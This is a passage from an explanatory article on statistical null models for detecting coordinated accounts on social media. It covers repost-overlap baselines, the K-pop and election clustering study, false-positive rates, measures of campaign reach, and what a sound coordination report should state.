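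The study also estimated the influence of accounts that a person had reposted. If those accounts had previously expressed pro-European views, the chance that the person's next post did so rose by about 22 percentage points. The estimate relies on strong assumptions about unmeasured causes, such as shared political interests. If it is roughly right, people who repost the same accounts will come to express more similar views without coordinating.

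### Baselines with communities and interests

Additional constraints can bring some of these causes into the null model. In a degree-corrected block model, the analyst first sorts accounts into communities. *The Statistical Physics of Real-World Networks* (2018) gives a formula under which the odds of a link between accounts i and j are

x_i x_j × q / (1 − q),

where x_i and x_j reflect the accounts' degrees and q depends only on their communities. *The Fitness-Corrected Block Model* (2022) applies the same maximum-entropy framework to generate artificial social networks. For accounts and posts, y_α for the post replaces x_j, and q depends on the account's community and the post's. In the two-party debate, this model would predict the correct average overlap of 4 between supporters of the same party.

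Interests can also vary along a scale. Suppose every post α has a known political score v_α, from −1 for the left to 1 for the right. If the null model also preserves the average total score of the posts each account reposts, the BiCM derivation gives odds of

x_i y_α × exp(u_i v_α),

where u_i is positive for accounts that lean right. If all scores are either −1 or 1, this model preserves how many posts from each side an account reposts.

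Another kind of constraint rules out impossible links. In *Stochastic Degree Sequence Model with Edge Constraints (SDSM-EC) for Backbone Extraction*, Neal and Neal (2023) added prohibited links to a model that preserves both sets of degrees on average, and tested it on data about young children's play. On social media, the analyst could prohibit links between an account and posts that disappeared before the account existed. Suppose two new accounts could have seen only the last 100 of 1,000 equally popular posts, and each reposted 20 of those 100. A model that allows links to all 1,000 posts predicts that the accounts will have 0.4 reposted posts in common on average, while one that allows links only to the last 100 predicts 4.

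Axelrod and Paolillo inferred interests from the reposts because they did not know the communities or the scores in advance. They took 73,097 accounts that had each reposted at least 20 posts in the week of the midterms, and used only posts with at least ten reposters. For each entry in the account-post table, they subtracted the value expected given the account's activity and the post's popularity. They then used singular value decomposition, which summarises a large table by a few underlying dimensions, to place each account in a "latent sharing space". A clustering algorithm found four groups in this space.

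To find candidates for coordination, they compared each account with its three most similar accounts. Let a be the number of posts that both reposted, b and c the numbers that only one of them reposted, and d the number that neither did. The standard measure of association is

ϕ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

The paper gives the denominator as √(abcd), presumably by mistake, since this would be zero for two accounts with identical reposts. The distribution of ϕ had two peaks, and the team treated accounts with ϕ of at least about 0.67 as candidates. Two accounts with 30 reposts each would reach that threshold if they shared about 20.

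| Cluster | Accounts | Candidates | Candidates' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-pop fans, mainly of BTS | 9,652 | 1,212 | 12.6% |
| Political right | 20,965 | 424 | 2.0% |
| Political left, including Taylor Swift fans | 12,764 | 381 | 3.0% |
| Political left, more partisan | 29,278 | 258 | 0.9% |

More than half of the candidates were in the K-pop cluster, so a search for election interference that stopped at the list of candidates would mostly have found music fans. The clusters also helped clarify what messages meant. Swift's fans urged one another to "vote red", meaning her album *Red*, but a text search could easily mistake the phrase for support for the Republicans.

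A significance test would have flagged almost all the accounts, even at a level of 0.0001 with a Bonferroni correction, partly because the team had already selected the most similar pairs. The test also treats all posts as equally popular, as the hypergeometric model does. With 50,000 such posts, two accounts with 30 reposts each would need only five in common to be flagged. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of weak baselines, but it doesn't show that the BiCM would have flagged nearly everyone.

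The latent space helped explain the candidates but was not used to select them, so it was not itself a null model. Axelrod and Paolillo believe the K-pop candidates cooperated more closely than award voters usually do, but their data do not show who ran the accounts.

Each added constraint removes false alarms, but it may also hide a campaign confined to one community. Suppose 50 of the 500 supporters of one party are hired accounts that all repost the same 20 posts. A baseline with two communities, one per party, still predicts an overlap of only about 4 between any two hired accounts, so their actual overlap of 20 stands out. But a clustering algorithm might put the 50 accounts in a community of their own and their 20 posts in another. The model would then give each hired account a probability of 1 of reposting each of those posts, so it would predict an overlap of exactly 20 and the p-value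 would be 1.

To reduce this risk, analysts can define communities using other information, such as party membership or reposts from an earlier period, and repeat the test with broad and narrow communities. A link that disappears only when the communities become very small deserves a closer look, because the model may be treating either a campaign or a circle of friends as an ordinary community.

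### How many flagged accounts are coordinated

Even a seemingly accurate test can flag mostly ordinary people if coordination is rare. Suppose 500 of 100,000 accounts are coordinated, and a test detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 400 coordinated accounts and 995 ordinary ones, so only 29% of the 1,395 flagged accounts are coordinated. To raise that share to 90% while still detecting 400 coordinated accounts, the test could wrongly flag only about 44 of the 99,500 ordinary accounts, or about one in 2,200.

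The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not solve this problem, because it does not count fans or party supporters who depart from the null model as false alarms.

Vargas and colleagues tested a weekly classifier on unfamiliar communities, and its flags were less reliable when campaigns were rarer. When a quarter of the communities were campaigns, 60% of what it flagged was campaign activity. This fell to 28% when a tenth were campaigns. The lower share of campaigns would by itself have reduced the figure to about 33%, and the classifier also had fewer campaigns to learn from.

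A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. If it also had 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, both tests would flag 320 coordinated accounts and about 10 ordinary ones, so 97% of the accounts flagged twice would be coordinated. But fans who repost the same posts also tend to use the same hashtags. If the second test flagged half of the 995 ordinary accounts, only 39% of the accounts flagged twice would be coordinated. A different kind of evidence, such as records of who controls the accounts, is therefore more useful than another measure of overlap.

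### Significance and influence

A p-value doesn't measure how many people a campaign reached. If two accounts with 40 followers between them repost the same 30 obscure posts, the p-value for that overlap can be extremely small, even though hardly anyone sees the reposts.

Di Marco, Brunetti and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Evaluation of Nodes Influence in Information Cascades*, measured the reach of coordinated accounts in Nizzoli and colleagues' data on the 2019 British election. They reconstructed each cascade, the tree of reposts that grows from one post, by assuming that people reposted from the latest reposter they followed. They treated accounts joined by the strongest 1% of similarity links as coordinated, and defined their influence as the number of other accounts that reposted directly from them.

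In the largest cascades, coordinated accounts influenced about 10% of the accounts. In simulated trees, an ideal arrangement with unlimited coordinated accounts influenced about 60%, but it required about 30% of all accounts to be coordinated, compared with about 1% in the largest real cascades. The real coordinated accounts also had much less influence than the same number of well-placed ones, and only about as much as accounts placed at random.

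In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) calculated the maximum influence the same number of accounts could have had with the best possible placement. In larger British cascades, the real accounts often achieved about 10% of that maximum.

The same study found much greater potential influence in several labelled information operations. It simulated a message spreading through each repost network, starting from the campaign accounts. Each newly reached account had one chance, with a 0.3 probability of success, to pass the message to each account that had reposted its posts. In most of the Iranian operations and the Ecuadorian one, campaign accounts reached more of the network than the same number of accounts from its most tightly connected core. Russian, Chinese and Thai operations generally did less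 well.

Twitter had attributed the other accounts to operations, but the British accounts had only behaved alike, and some may have been ordinary activists. Uneven records in the labelled datasets can also distort which accounts look central. The simulation ignores timing, ranking algorithms and differences in people's interests, and Di Marco and colleagues describe its results as "structural diffusion potential".

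Reaching people is also different from persuading them. *CoSimRec* (2026) simulated coordinated accounts trying to influence recommendation systems. Their success varied with the dataset and the algorithm, and the results suggest that coordination works best when it matches the signals that raise content in the ranking. The study measured exposure separately from modelled uptake and did not measure persuasion.

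### What a sound report should state

Readers can judge a claim of coordination only if the report explains how the analyst reached it. It should state:

- The constraints of the null model, whether they are hard or soft, and which ordinary causes of overlap they leave out. Catalano and Mantegna also recommend comparing models by the distribution of overlaps they predict, because a list of constraints does not show how strict a test will be.
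- The population, including search terms, dates, activity filters and the number of accounts that each filter removed.
- The number of tests and the correction for them. If the scores are not calibrated p-values, the report should say so, as Silva and colleagues do.
- How the analyst chose the control accounts, how complete their records are, and how many of them the test flagged. Without an estimate of the false-positive rate, nobody can work out what share of the flagged accounts is likely to be coordinated.
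- Whether the finding holds under another null model and, for tests of timing, with other time windows. A significantly dense group is weak support, since Iannucci and colleagues found one in nearly every dataset.
- The outside evidence for any claim of deception, such as login records, payments, internal documents or an admission by the organisers. Pacheco and colleagues designed their method to find coordination whether its purpose is harmful or benign, and the null models in use do not measure intent either. Without outside evidence, a report can say that accounts acted more alike than the model predicts, but not that they are fake or that someone hired them.
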